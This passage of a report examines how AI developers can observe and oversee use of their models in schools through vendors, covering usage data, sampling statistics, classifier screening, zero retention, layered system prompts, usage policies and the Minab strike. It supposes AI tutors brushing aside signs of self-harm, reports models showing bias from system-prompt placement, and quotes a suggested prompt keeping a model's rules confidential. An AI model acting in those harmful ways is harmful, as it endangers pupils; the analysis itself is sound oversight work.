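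These percentages are less reassuring than they look, because they cover only conversations that OpenAI had already picked out as self-testing. They exclude a pupil who pastes in a worksheet and copies the answers. For the broader set of homework messages, OpenAI concedes that it can't yet tell how often people are practising and how often they just want a quick answer, which is probably what a head teacher would most like to know.

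OpenAI's homework analysis covers ChatGPT users, so it leaves out pupils who use a vendor's tutor built on the same models. OpenAI reports that people aged 18 to 21 make up about a quarter of the users analysed, but it gives no figure for younger pupils. It also doesn't give the sample size. It did for its 2025 usage study, which drew on 1.5 million chat logs, according to WNKY's *ChatGPT used for personal lives, such as schoolwork, over professional use*.

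OpenAI also counted 1.9 million messages about teachers' tasks between January 1 and July 16, or about 70,000 a week. Of these 1.9 million, 900,000 were about report cards and progress reports. The weekly figure is so much smaller than the homework figure that the method probably detects only messages that are clearly from teachers.

Even a complete record of conversations would miss much of what matters in a school. Anthropic (2026) listed 24 behaviours that show skill in using AI and looked for them in 9,830 conversations from one week in January, but could observe only 11 of the behaviours. The other 13, such as being honest about AI's role in a piece of work, happen outside the chat. A teacher can ask a pupil whether they wrote an essay themselves, but the developer sees only the conversation that helped produce it.

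Surveys can fill some of these gaps. For the June report, Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. It could do this because they were its own users. It can't contact a vendor's pupils unless the vendor or the school helps, and it would probably also need parents' agreement to survey children.

### Reports and samples from a vendor

The vendor normally has the pupils' text whichever route it uses, so it can look for problems that the developer can't see. The developer needs only the results, so no additional company has to handle children's messages. But the vendor is then reporting on its own product and may be tempted to report numbers that sound good. For example, ALX's figure of 200,000 learners shows how many people its learning companion reaches, but not how good the help is.

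Checking a sample of conversations gives the developer something firmer, but a small sample is weak evidence about rare harms. Suppose a vendor's tutor handles 2 million conversations a month and its staff check a random 1%, or 20,000. Suppose also that the tutor does something harmful once in every 50,000 conversations, such as brushing aside a sign of self-harm. There would be 40 cases a month. The probability that none of them is in the sample is

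(1 − 1/50,000)^20,000 ≈ e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67.

So in about two months out of three, the vendor could honestly report that it had found nothing.

The same formula gives the highest rate of harm that is still compatible with a clean sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, this is the rate *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^20,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700.

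With 2 million conversations a month, that is 300 cases, so a clean sample rules out more than about 300 cases a month but can't rule out 200. This also assumes the staff recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they notice only half, the limit rises to about 600.

A bigger sample helps, but it takes a lot of time to check. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a problem that occurs once in 50,000 conversations, the vendor would need to check about 150,000 conversations, or 7.5% of the month's total. Even the original 20,000 would take about 670 hours at two minutes each, roughly a month's work for four people.

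It makes more sense to screen every conversation with a classifier first. If the classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it would flag 36 of the 40 harmful conversations and about 20,000 harmless ones. Staff would read about as many conversations as they would with a random sample, but they would find up to 36 harmful ones a month instead of an average of 0.4. This is worse for privacy, because staff would be reading the conversations in which pupils are most likely to have said something sensitive.

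Random samples are still useful for finding problems that nobody trained the classifier to recognise. They are also good for measuring ordinary bad teaching, which is much more common than emergencies. If the tutor made a mathematical mistake in one conversation out of 200, a sample of 20,000 conversations would contain about 100 examples. A vendor could give the developer a decent estimate of how often the tutor makes such mistakes, though neither company would learn much about rare emergencies.

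The developer also has to trust that the sample is random. A vendor that checks only its three most enthusiastic schools will get a flattering result. If the contract includes a right to audit, the developer could choose the conversations by number and let the vendor's staff read them.

### Studies with schools

None of these methods can show whether pupils learn more. In its August report, OpenAI describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high-school maths students in Turkey. Students with unrestricted access to AI did better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later test without it. An AI tutor that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this problem. A developer with only the practice conversations would have seen the unrestricted version as a success.

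The trial is also a reason to study each vendor's product separately, since the tutor's setup made so much difference. OpenAI had a similar experience with study mode, a version of ChatGPT instructed to guide students rather than simply answer them. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for two exams. One group used ordinary online resources without AI, and the others could use one of two versions of study mode. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than the first group in microeconomics, but OpenAI couldn't distinguish their neuroscience results from the first group's. Technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

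OpenAI concluded that it needed to follow learners for longer than one exam, and it is now trying to do so in Estonia, where the national AI Leap programme gives secondary school students ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI developed measurement tools with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative, an education research group. In March 2026 it announced that the three organisations would study the tools with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. The work includes a randomised trial.

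Classifiers search conversations, with names removed, for "learning moments", such as a student correcting a mistake. Other programs grade each moment on whether the student achieved their aim and whether the model followed good teaching practice. A third set compares the same student's conversations over time to look for changes, such as in persistence or how well the student plans their work. Students also take established tests of memory, critical thinking and creativity. Schools can add exam scores, attendance and classroom observations.

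By August, ChatGPT Edu was reaching more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers in Estonia. OpenAI reported that the research was under way but had not yet established any learning outcomes. AI Leap's design is promising, but it is less independent than it could be because the company that supplies the chatbot helped build the instruments for evaluating it.

This kind of research needs more information about each child than any other method. To follow a student for months, the researchers have to link all of that student's conversations, even if they replace the name with a code. Once they add exam scores and attendance, someone who knows the school might be able to identify the student.

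It is also easiest to do with the developer's own product. But OpenAI plans to release the tools publicly, and a vendor could then run them on its own records and send OpenAI only the scores. That would bring some of the benefits to schools that never deal with OpenAI, if vendors wanted to do the work.

*Claude for Teachers* describes a smaller plan, in which Anthropic will pilot an evaluation of the product of that name in Detroit's public schools, looking at teachers' wellbeing and practice. Teachers also get this product directly from the developer, and the announced aims don't include what pupils learn.

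### Testing the finished product from outside

A tester who pretends to be a pupil can avoid most of these privacy problems. They can type the 13-year-old's sentence into the tutor in 50 different wordings to see how it responds, or repeatedly request help for a struggling pupil, changing only the pupil's name. This works just as well through an intermediary, because the tester is testing the whole product, including the vendor's system prompt. A developer could do this itself if its customers gave it test accounts. The main weakness is that testing doesn't show how often real pupils send similar messages.

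Little public testing of this kind measures teaching quality. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, had rated more than 2,800 education products for their learning potential. In January 2026 it paused those ratings to concentrate on AI risk assessments, which are meant to identify the products that pose the greatest safety and security risks to children. EdReports, an American nonprofit that reviews school curricula, reported this in its September 2026 study *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (K-12 means kindergarten to the end of high school).

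EdReports examined ten companies that sell teaching materials: four large publishers, three mid-sized curriculum providers and three digital-first firms. It compared what the companies made public about their products but didn't test the products. Every company claimed in some form that its AI supports teachers rather than replacing them. Only one cited outside evidence about its AI tool's effect on student outcomes. Several relied on studies of products that predated the AI features.

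None of the study's tutoring and writing tool companies clearly named the underlying model on their own websites. EdReports identified two of the models by searching elsewhere. So a tester who found a serious fault in one of these tutors might not know which developer to tell. The problem extends beyond these ten companies. *Opening the Book*, from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), scored the public information of more than 100 education technology companies for transparency and gave them an average of 4 out of 16.

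*Key Insights From a Scan of AI Tools for K-12 Teachers* (2026), from the American Institutes for Research, is also a quick survey of the market. Some efforts go further. Researchers at Boston University are inviting companies to submit their AI tools for independent evaluation, and a group called Accelerate is funding similar work. Learning Commons, which builds infrastructure for education technology, offers tools that score an AI model's output against research on learning. These scoring tools are meant for the companies building the products, so a developer could run them on its model before any school used it. The developer would still need to test the vendor's version, since the vendor's system prompt can make the model a worse tutor.

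### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints can reveal effects that no sample of conversations would, such as a pupil no longer going to lessons or a teacher having to reteach a whole topic. They are also an efficient way to find rare harms. If schools noticed and reported one in ten of the 40 harmful conversations a month in the sampling example, the developer would hear about four, while the random sample would usually contain none.

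Complaints depend on people noticing a problem, and some problems are much easier to notice than others. A parent who finds a cruel reply on a child's screen may well write to the school, but a pupil who learns the wrong way to divide fractions won't know there is anything to report. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how common a problem is, since a school that reports ten incidents may be paying more attention than one that reports none.

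A school has no obvious place to send a complaint about a model. Anthropic has a reporting scheme on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders can tell companies about security flaws. But Anthropic's policy there excludes "content issues with model prompts and responses", which would cover almost anything a teacher wanted to report about an AI tutor. Anthropic may well accept such reports elsewhere, but a teacher would first have to know that the tutor uses Claude and then find the right place to send the report.

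Most complaints will go to the vendor, because its name is on the product and it controls any "report a problem" button. If the fault lies in the model, the vendor has to send the developer the exchange, the system prompt and the model version so that the developer can reproduce the problem. On Bedrock, the developer has no other copy of the exchange. The vendor can usually remove the pupil's name first, but a distressing conversation may still identify the child.

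Developers also get informal feedback. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran workshops for teachers across the US with the Walton Family Foundation, and it says that what it learned about teachers' difficulties can help its product teams. Workshops are a good way to hear about small annoyances that nobody would file a complaint about. But these teachers came to learn ChatGPT, and a teacher who has given up on a vendor's tutor is unlikely to attend.

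### What developers publish about use

Developers may know more than they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how open they are about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes in the indicators and the companies may explain part of the drop, but some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to share. Companies revealed least in several areas, including how people use the models and what effects this has. In the first edition, in 2023, none of the ten companies was open about its feedback mechanisms.

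IBM scored 95, so a high score is possible. Anthropic and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. xAI tied for the lowest score, 14, in the same year that it announced its plan to bring Grok to a million students in El Salvador.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since published more about how people use their models. Anthropic released the grouped data from its pilot with outside researchers, and its Economic Index now gives monthly results that separate API traffic from chat. But neither company's figures identify pupils who use its models through a vendor as a separate group, so a district that bought a maths tutor built on one of these models can't look up how the model performs in other schools.

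## What stays out of the developer's sight, and why?

Four things limit what a developer can see of its model's use in schools. Several companies may stand between the developer and the classroom, and much of what matters never appears in conversations with the model. Privacy rules require some text to be deleted, and a developer that publishes its model as a file can see almost nothing of how people use it. Better contracts could help a lot when information has to pass through other companies, but they could do almost nothing when anyone can download the model.

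### The accountability horizon

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see along its supply chain. A company generally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those organisations deal with, but it may know nothing about anyone further away. The reseller and the district in the invented maths tutor case are beyond the developer's horizon.

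The developer affects far more people than it can see. Cen and colleagues call everyone downstream of an organisation, including end users, its "descendants", because its behaviour affects all of them. If the developer retires a version of its model, pupils in all 40 schools get a somewhat different tutor, though the developer has never heard of their district.

Risks are hard to assess in advance because someone would have to know both how the developer built the model and how a school uses it. Cobbe and colleagues think that often nobody knows enough about both, and they conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach to governing such supply chains. That seems too strong for schools, since a developer can foresee that unhappy children will talk to an AI maths tutor without knowing which schools use it. Their point about records is harder to answer. A company doesn't know what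 information to keep if it doesn't know who might later demand an explanation.

Some of the distance between developers and schools results from companies' choices. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), companies in a supply chain keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI providers arrange their contracts to keep control while minimising their legal accountability. For example, a provider may reserve the right to change or withdraw its service whenever it likes while disclaiming responsibility for what happens through it. A developer that pleads ignorance may therefore have written the terms that kept it uninformed, although this doesn't prove that it wanted to be.

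A developer can miss a lot even when it deals directly with the company that serves the schools. Suppose the tutoring company's 40 schools have 500 pupils each, and all 20,000 pupils reach the model through one account. At one school, pupils discover how to make the tutor do their homework, and use at that school doubles. The account's total use rises by 1/40, or 2.5%, which nobody is likely to notice.

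Now suppose that classifiers normally flag one conversation in 1,000, and that the rate at one school rises to ten in 1,000. If the schools use the tutor equally, the rate for the whole account becomes

(39 × 1 + 1 × 10) / 40 = 1.225 per 1,000.

Someone might spot an increase of about 22%, but they couldn't tell that it all came from one school, or whether it involved one pupil or fifty.

The vendor could solve most of this by attaching to each request a random code for the school it came from. Whoever did the monitoring would see that one school had ten times the usual rate and could ask the vendor about it, without learning the school's name. A code for each pupil would reveal more, such as that one child had written something worrying on nine evenings, but it would also let another company follow that child for months.

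Cobbe and colleagues suggest "know your customer" checks, like those banks carry out, along with monitoring for misuse. They concede that these would let a provider see only a step or two further along the supply chain. To see beyond that, the developer would need each intermediary to pass information about its customers back up the chain. A reseller might well refuse, because the developer could use that information to sell directly to the reseller's schools.

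### Layers of instructions

A pupil's message can reach the model along with several sets of instructions. The developer may set basic rules, the vendor adds a system prompt for its tutor, and a district might add its own preferences. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that each organisation can see only its own additions. If the model treats a group of people badly, none of them can tell whether the cause is their own prompt, somebody else's or the combination.

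This slightly overstates what developers can't see, because the monitoring log on a developer's own API may include the vendor's prompt. But the vendor still can't see the developer's instructions, and on a cloud platform such as Bedrock, the developer can't see the vendor's instructions either.

Instructions that are reasonable on their own can combine badly. Suppose the tutoring company tells the model to stay on maths unless a pupil seems upset, and then to respond warmly and give a helpline number. The district limits replies to 25 words because it wants pupils to read less on screen. A pupil who writes "i dont want to be here anymore" then gets a kind sentence but no phone number. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes this general problem, in which a risk comes from the interaction between different companies' technologies and appears only when someone uses the finished product.

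Neumann and colleagues also found that models can respond differently to the same information depending on where it is placed. They told six commercial models that the user fitted one of 50 descriptions, such as a religion or a disability, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. The models then described various demographic groups and, in a separate experiment, ranked cases in 40 scenarios about allocating resources. All six models showed more bias in their descriptions when the information was in the system prompt. In one scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients differently and switched to a stereotyped dialect when the system prompt, rather than the user's message, identified the user as Black.

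These models date from around 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But a vendor could easily put "this pupil has dyslexia" in a system prompt, and a developer that tests its model without that line won't see its effect.

A vendor could fairly easily send the developer a copy of its standard system prompt whenever it made a change, since the prompt contains no pupil's words. Neumann and colleagues want auditors to examine system prompts as well as training data and outputs. Vendors may object that the prompt is a large part of what distinguishes their product from a competitor's. Microsoft has suggested a prompt that has the model decline to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

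### What education platforms disclose

The horizon also limits what schools can see. Brown wants organisations that use AI to have a way to report faults up the supply chain, but a teacher can't use it without knowing that the product contains AI and whose model it uses.

Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *We'll Fix It Later*, audited the public policies of 48 education platforms. Eighteen served American schools. Most of the others served either American universities and adult learners or Indian pupils preparing for exams. Two people scored each platform from 0 to 2 on five subjects, including AI. A platform got 0 for not mentioning AI, 1 for general remarks about personalisation, and 2 for naming AI and explaining how it used data for training or made automated decisions.

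Sixteen of the 48 platforms disclosed nothing meaningful about AI, even though their products had visible AI features. Another 21 got the middle score, and only 11 got the top one.

The scorers looked only at pages within one or two clicks of the homepage, so some of the 16 may explain their AI in a help centre or in a contract with the school. This makes the audit better evidence of what a parent could find in a few minutes than of what a district's lawyers could obtain. The scorers also agreed on the AI score for only 77% of the platforms, the lowest agreement for any subject.

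A platform could get the top score for AI without naming the developer. A list of the companies that receive pupils' data would be more useful for identifying the developer, and 44% of the platforms named such companies. But if a vendor runs Claude on Bedrock, the list might include Amazon but not Anthropic, which receives no text.

Nair and Greenstadt also interviewed 12 people who worked in education technology or used it in schools. They described companies that heard a lot about usability and learning outcomes but little about privacy, and could take this to mean that no privacy issue was urgent. Some companies relied on their cloud provider for protection, while schools relied on the vendor's documents. One teacher's school had nobody responsible for AI or privacy, so questions went to the principal, "our go-to tech guy". With so few interviews, it's hard to know how common any of this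 is.

The audit offers some evidence about what might help. Platforms for American schools scored significantly higher on children's consent, which US law covers specifically, but had no comparable advantage on AI or accountability. Nair and Greenstadt infer that companies improve on whatever a rule makes specific and enforceable. That explanation is plausible, though the platforms may differ in other ways. It would take a vendor little effort to name its model's developer on a web page.

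### What the conversation leaves out

Even if the developer could read every conversation between pupils and the tutor, it would still have trouble telling how old the pupils were, because an adult returning to education could have written the girl's message. This is the easiest gap to fill, since the vendor has her year group and could include it in the system prompt. The results on system prompts are a reason to test first whether adding it changes the replies in unwanted ways.

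Developers find it harder to know what teachers do with the model's work. Suppose two teachers each upload the same 30 essays to a marking assistant, which proposes a mark for each one. One teacher reads all the essays, agrees with the marks and saves them, while the other saves the marks without reading the essays. The text sent to and from the model is identical in both cases, so the developer can't tell from it which teacher read the essays.

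The vendor could record how long each essay was on screen and how many marks the teacher changed. A teacher who approves 30 essays in 40 seconds hasn't read them. But an essay may stay open for ten minutes only because the teacher stepped away, and teachers might reasonably resent software that times them.

Evidence that a child has learned something usually comes later and from somewhere else, such as the test without AI in the Turkish trial. A developer can study this in schools that agree to take part. To know whether every pupil has learned, it would need the exam results of millions of children, which few parents would want it to have.

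### Records that nobody keeps, to protect children

Under OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance*, as it stood in April 2026, a vendor should set up zero data retention before processing personal data of children under 13 or under the applicable age of digital consent. This protects children because text that OpenAI doesn't store can't leak from OpenAI later. As an example of school data leaking, Nair and Greenstadt cite a 2024 incident at PowerSchool, a maker of school records software, that affected tens of millions of records.

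The drawback is that the developer may have the fewest records of the youngest children's conversations. Suppose a vendor calls OpenAI's API directly and uses zero retention only where it is required, for children under 13. A 12-year-old boy and a 14-year-old girl each receive a cruel reply from the vendor's AI tutor, and their parents complain three weeks later. OpenAI may still have the girl's exchange in its 30-day monitoring log, but it has no stored copy of the boy's. In practice, the vendor might choose zero retention for the whole product because one class can include children both under and over 13, and OpenAI would then have neither exchange.

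Under zero retention, software can still check messages and act on them as they pass through, because neither step requires anyone to keep the text. A classifier can scan a message before the pupil sees a reply, and the software can then block the reply, show a helpline number or alert the vendor. Anthropic, for instance, still runs real-time classifiers for customers with temporary zero retention on its most capable models. OpenAI expects vendors to take reasonable steps of their own, which may include content filters, monitoring and a way to escalate high-risk conversations. It doesn't specify in the guidance which of its own filters still operate under zero retention.

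But if a filter works only in real time and misses the girl's sentence, the developer can't go back and look for it. Without examples of missed sentences, the developer will also find it harder to improve the filter. It could count alerts without keeping the text, but it couldn't tell how many were false alarms.

The tutoring company's log can fill much of this gap. Zero retention applies to OpenAI's copy, so the company can still keep the whole conversation with the pupil's account number, if the law and its contract with the district allow it. It can then search a term's messages, warn the school and send OpenAI a troubling exchange with the name removed.

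This depends on the vendor having the staff and inclination to do it. A former startup founder told Nair and Greenstadt that security would be "a second base layer", which the company would start adding once it had its pilots. The child's words would also still be on a server, possibly one less secure than OpenAI's.

OpenAI could see everything if it stored every conversation, but for most children the risk would outweigh the benefit. Few of their conversations will ever need investigating, and a breach could expose all of them. If the vendor kept a log, OpenAI could get most of what it needed by asking about it after a specific complaint.

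### Models that anyone can download

A downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer by default. The file contains the numbers that make up the model, and whoever downloads it chooses the software to run it. A ministry could use it to run a tutor for every school in the country on servers with no outside connection.

The developer could build reporting into the software it supplies with the model, but the ministry could use different software. The developer could also use the licence to require incident reports, but people can pass on copies of the model, so it often wouldn't know whom to ask. Download counts don't help much either, because a single download could serve anywhere from no pupils to a million.

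The developer can't regain sight of copies already in circulation. It can decide before release whether to publish the model, but afterwards it depends on outside tests and on users who choose to get in touch. The ministry may see more than a district that buys a finished tutor, because it holds the logs, can read all the system prompts, and can keep testing the same version for as long as it likes. Its staff may not have time to do this.

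### The strike on a school in Iran

The best-known recent case of a developer not knowing how its model was used is military. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. US Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform supplied by Palantir that includes Anthropic's Claude among other AI tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports a June interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "we don't know exactly how these models were used".

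Some facts are fairly well established. According to Amnesty International, the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. Other counts are higher. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk missile. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, although many people were presumably working on them at once.

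Claude's part in this is disputed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One (2026) argues against calling the military's system "Claude-based", because Claude is one component of a larger platform that dates to the 2010s. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says only that Maven takes in some data from language models such as Claude. None of these reports establishes that Claude had any role in choosing the school.

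Accounts of the cause also differ. Semafor's sources blamed people. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that the note went unseen and the military's systems didn't share information. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), a Pentagon review reportedly listed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing factors. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

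These explanations could all be partly right, since software can process old data correctly and a hurried officer can then approve the result. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers called for publication in July, but the review had still not been released in September.

Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here". The Next Web finds this hard to reconcile with his not knowing how the military used Claude. He may have meant that military procedure requires a person to approve each strike. But that requirement doesn't show that anyone followed it, just as a school's rule that teachers must check every mark doesn't show that anyone read the essays.

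Anthropic had refused to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and it was suing the government after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. But its rules on military use didn't give it the records it needed to check what had happened in Minab. Schools need much less secrecy than an army at war, and a district that wanted Anthropic to investigate a harmful reply could ask the vendor to send Anthropic the exchange the same day.

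## What do developers require of companies that serve children, and do they check?

Anthropic and OpenAI let vendors build products for under-18s if the vendors add their own safeguards and obey children's privacy laws. Anthropic says it will audit these vendors, while OpenAI only reserves the right to do so. In its rules for minors, neither company commits to publishing audit findings, so a school can read the conditions but can't easily tell whether its vendor meets them.

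### The rules for products that minors use

These rules matter especially for Claude because Anthropic restricts its own consumer services to adults, according to its *Child safety guidance for developers*. Children who use Claude with Anthropic's permission therefore usually do so through another company's product. Anthropic first allowed this in June 2024, and its *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) gave tutoring and test preparation as examples of possible benefits for younger users.

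Anthropic now sets out its conditions in guidelines for organisations serving minors. OpenAI sets out its own in the guidance that contains its zero-retention rule for young children.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Products for under-18s | Allowed | Allowed |
| Age checks | One of several suggested measures | Where the law requires them or the product calls for them |
| Filters and monitoring | Suggested measures | Possible "reasonable steps", including a way to escalate high-risk conversations |
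| Privacy law | The vendor must comply and should say so publicly | The vendor is "solely responsible" |
| Telling pupils that they are talking to an AI | Compulsory | Suggested, as part of age-appropriate information about AI |
| Audits | "will periodically audit" | "reserves the right to audit" |
| Penalty | A request to add safeguards, then possible suspension or termination | Warnings, then possible suspension or termination |

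The wording gives vendors a lot of discretion. Anthropic's general policy requires products for minors to comply with its guidelines, but the guidelines mostly list measures that vendors "should" take and that "may include" age checks or filters. A vendor that did little more than publish a page of advice for pupils could argue that it had complied, though Anthropic might well disagree. OpenAI is firmer, saying vendors "must take reasonable steps", but it also leaves them to decide which steps are reasonable.

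Some of this flexibility makes sense, because a spelling game for seven-year-olds and a revision tool for 17-year-olds need different safeguards. Anthropic argues that the vendor is best placed to choose them because it controls the product and knows its users. That is a good argument for letting vendors choose filters and age checks, but they can't retrain the model. Anthropic says it may supply a child-safety system prompt for vendors to use. OpenAI advises vendors to use its newest flagship models, which have its latest protections, but this is only a "best practice", so a vendor can save money by using an older model without breaking a rule.

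In 2025, Google's terms for the Gemini API barred vendors from using it in services aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them, though Google may have changed these terms since. A ban is easier to understand than a list of safeguards, but it also excludes carefully designed products, such as a maths tutor with good safeguards.

Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download, had no separate conditions for children's products. It prohibited harming children and passing off the model's output as human work. If a vendor broke the licence, Meta could end it and require the vendor to delete the model, but Meta would have to rely on the vendor to delete it.

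One advantage of the Llama licence for schools was that it required products to display "Built with Llama". Anthropic requires vendors to tell users that they are talking to an AI but specifically says that they needn't mention Claude, so a vendor can keep the model's name from schools without breaking Anthropic's rules.

### Grading, admissions and misconduct

Anthropic has stricter rules for decisions that can affect a pupil's future. In education, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers:

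- admitting, rejecting or ranking applicants
- marking exams that determine admission, graduation or a professional qualification, except multiple-choice tests
- deciding that a student has cheated, or suspending or expelling them

When a school uses Claude to recommend any of these decisions, a qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone acts on it. That person must have enough training or experience to judge the output and the authority to change it, and remains responsible for the result. The student must also be told that AI was used.

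The teacher who saved 30 proposed marks without reading the essays would break this rule if the marks counted towards graduation, but Anthropic couldn't tell that from the text it received.

Ordinary homework falls outside the rule, but some cases are harder to classify. In many American high schools, a term's essays count toward course grades, which determine who graduates, but a single essay usually doesn't decide the outcome. Recommending which 12-year-olds should join the top maths class isn't on the education list either, though it could affect what they study for years.

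Anthropic also exempts internal analysis that isn't the final recommendation. A vendor could argue that its cheating detector only produces a score and that the school makes the decision. That argument is reasonable if teachers investigate properly, but much less so if they punish everyone who scores above 80%.

Until recently, vendors that sold to institutions had a bigger exemption. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said the high-risk rules applied only to outputs that reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses. A company that sold a marking tool to an exam board could have argued that the rules didn't apply, even if students' diplomas depended on the marks.

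The policy that took effect on November 12, 2026 applies the rules to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation and no longer includes the business exemption. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of that year's changes as clarifications, but this one could matter a lot to a company that relied on the exemption. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 had a shorter rule that prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in education without human review.

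### How the rules pass through a cloud platform or reseller

Anthropic applies its policy to vendors on its own API, to customers of cloud platforms and authorised resellers, and to the people who use these companies' products. The 13-year-old with the maths worksheet is therefore a "user" under the policy, though she has almost certainly never heard of it. The policy also prohibits handing in AI-assisted work without permission or attribution, so if she copies out the tutor's answers against her teacher's instructions, she breaks Anthropic's rules as well as the school's.

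A policy can name someone who has never agreed to it. In the invented example, the tutoring company would accept the policy to use Claude, but the reseller and the district would be bound only by whatever flow-down terms their own contracts included. Each company can normally enforce those terms only against its direct customer. If the reseller left out a rule about adult supervision, the district might never learn that Anthropic wanted it.

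Amazon does some of the enforcement on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*, Amazon may run automated checks for breaches of a model provider's policy as well as its own. If its safety team sends a vendor an abuse report, the vendor should reply within 24 hours, investigate, fix the problem and tell Amazon what it did. The abuse report identifies a small sample of the prompts by number. But Bedrock's logging is off by default, so a vendor that hasn't turned it on and keeps no transcripts may be unable to look up those prompts. The steps Amazon describes don't include telling the developer or the school.

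Anthropic's penalties for vendors serving minors don't work well when the vendor uses its models through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic may act when a vendor has a "high violation rate", and can ultimately close the vendor's account. But on Bedrock, Anthropic receives no text from which to calculate that rate, and the vendor's account is with Amazon. Anthropic would have to rely on Amazon to find violations and act on them.

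Accountability can also fail because nobody upstream knows that children are using the product. Suppose a company builds a writing assistant for offices, and a reseller includes it in a software package for 12 secondary schools. The company has no age checks because it thinks all its users are adults. The reseller knows the customers are schools but can't change the product. A contract term requiring the reseller to ask before selling to schools would help, but only if the reseller remembered it when a sale was at stake.

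### Audits and suspensions

Anthropic promises to audit vendors "periodically", while OpenAI only reserves the right to audit them. Anthropic's commitment is stronger, because it would break its promise if it never audited anyone, but "periodically" could mean every month or every five years. Neither company explains in its rules for minors how it chooses which vendors to audit or whether its auditors test the product. An auditor could learn much more from an afternoon of posing as a 13-year-old than from asking the vendor to fill in a form.

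After an audit, Anthropic "may" ask a vendor to add the recommended safeguards if the vendor lacks them and has a high violation rate, but it doesn't commit to doing so. Read literally, this policy doesn't cover a vendor that has no safeguards but hasn't yet had many violations, even though an audit would be most useful for finding such vendors.

To judge enforcement, outsiders would need to know how many school vendors each developer audited in a year, how many had to make changes and how many lost access. Developers could publish these figures without naming the vendors. Anthropic reports publicly on its work under a set of child-safety principles, but these concern sexual abuse, so progress on them wouldn't show whether an AI maths tutor has an adequate filter for self-harm.

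Suspension is a hard penalty to use on a school vendor because it cuts off all the vendor's schools at once, perhaps in the week before exams. In a national programme, that could be every school in the country. Developers are likely to be more reluctant to suspend a vendor the more schools it serves, and the vendor probably knows this.

Anthropic can also warn a customer or limit its access. If an age check is missing, it could set a deadline in the school holidays for adding one, but it shouldn't wait that long if an AI tutor is encouraging self-harm.

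A vendor can be more precise because it controls each feature. MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, removed its chatbot Raina from its student products in January 2026 because of concerns that children could form unhealthy relationships with it. *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot* (Baires, 2026) reports that parents in Bend, Oregon, had protested and that school leaders later defended the chatbot. The parents didn't need to know whose model the chatbot used, because the vendor could withdraw it.

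A teacher who knows that an AI tutor uses Claude can also email Anthropic to report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs. But the rules for vendors don't entitle a district to demand an audit. Those rules are separate from promises made directly to schools, such as the safety and privacy commitments reported in Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (December 2, 2026).

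### The Los Angeles chatbot

In 2023 the Los Angeles school district hired AllHere, a small Boston company, for $6.2 million to build Ed, a chatbot that would answer questions from pupils and parents about grades, attendance and many other topics. AllHere had mostly sold a text-messaging system for reducing absences and had little or no experience with AI, according to *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026).

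The contract gave the district ownership of the chatbot and a 2% royalty if other districts used it. AllHere had to follow the district's security policies and couldn't store pupils' data outside the United States without written consent. When the district launched Ed in March 2024, its superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, assured the audience that no information would leave the district's community, Government Technology reported. AllHere's *Next Generation of Personalized Learning* promised that former educators with background checks would oversee the AI.

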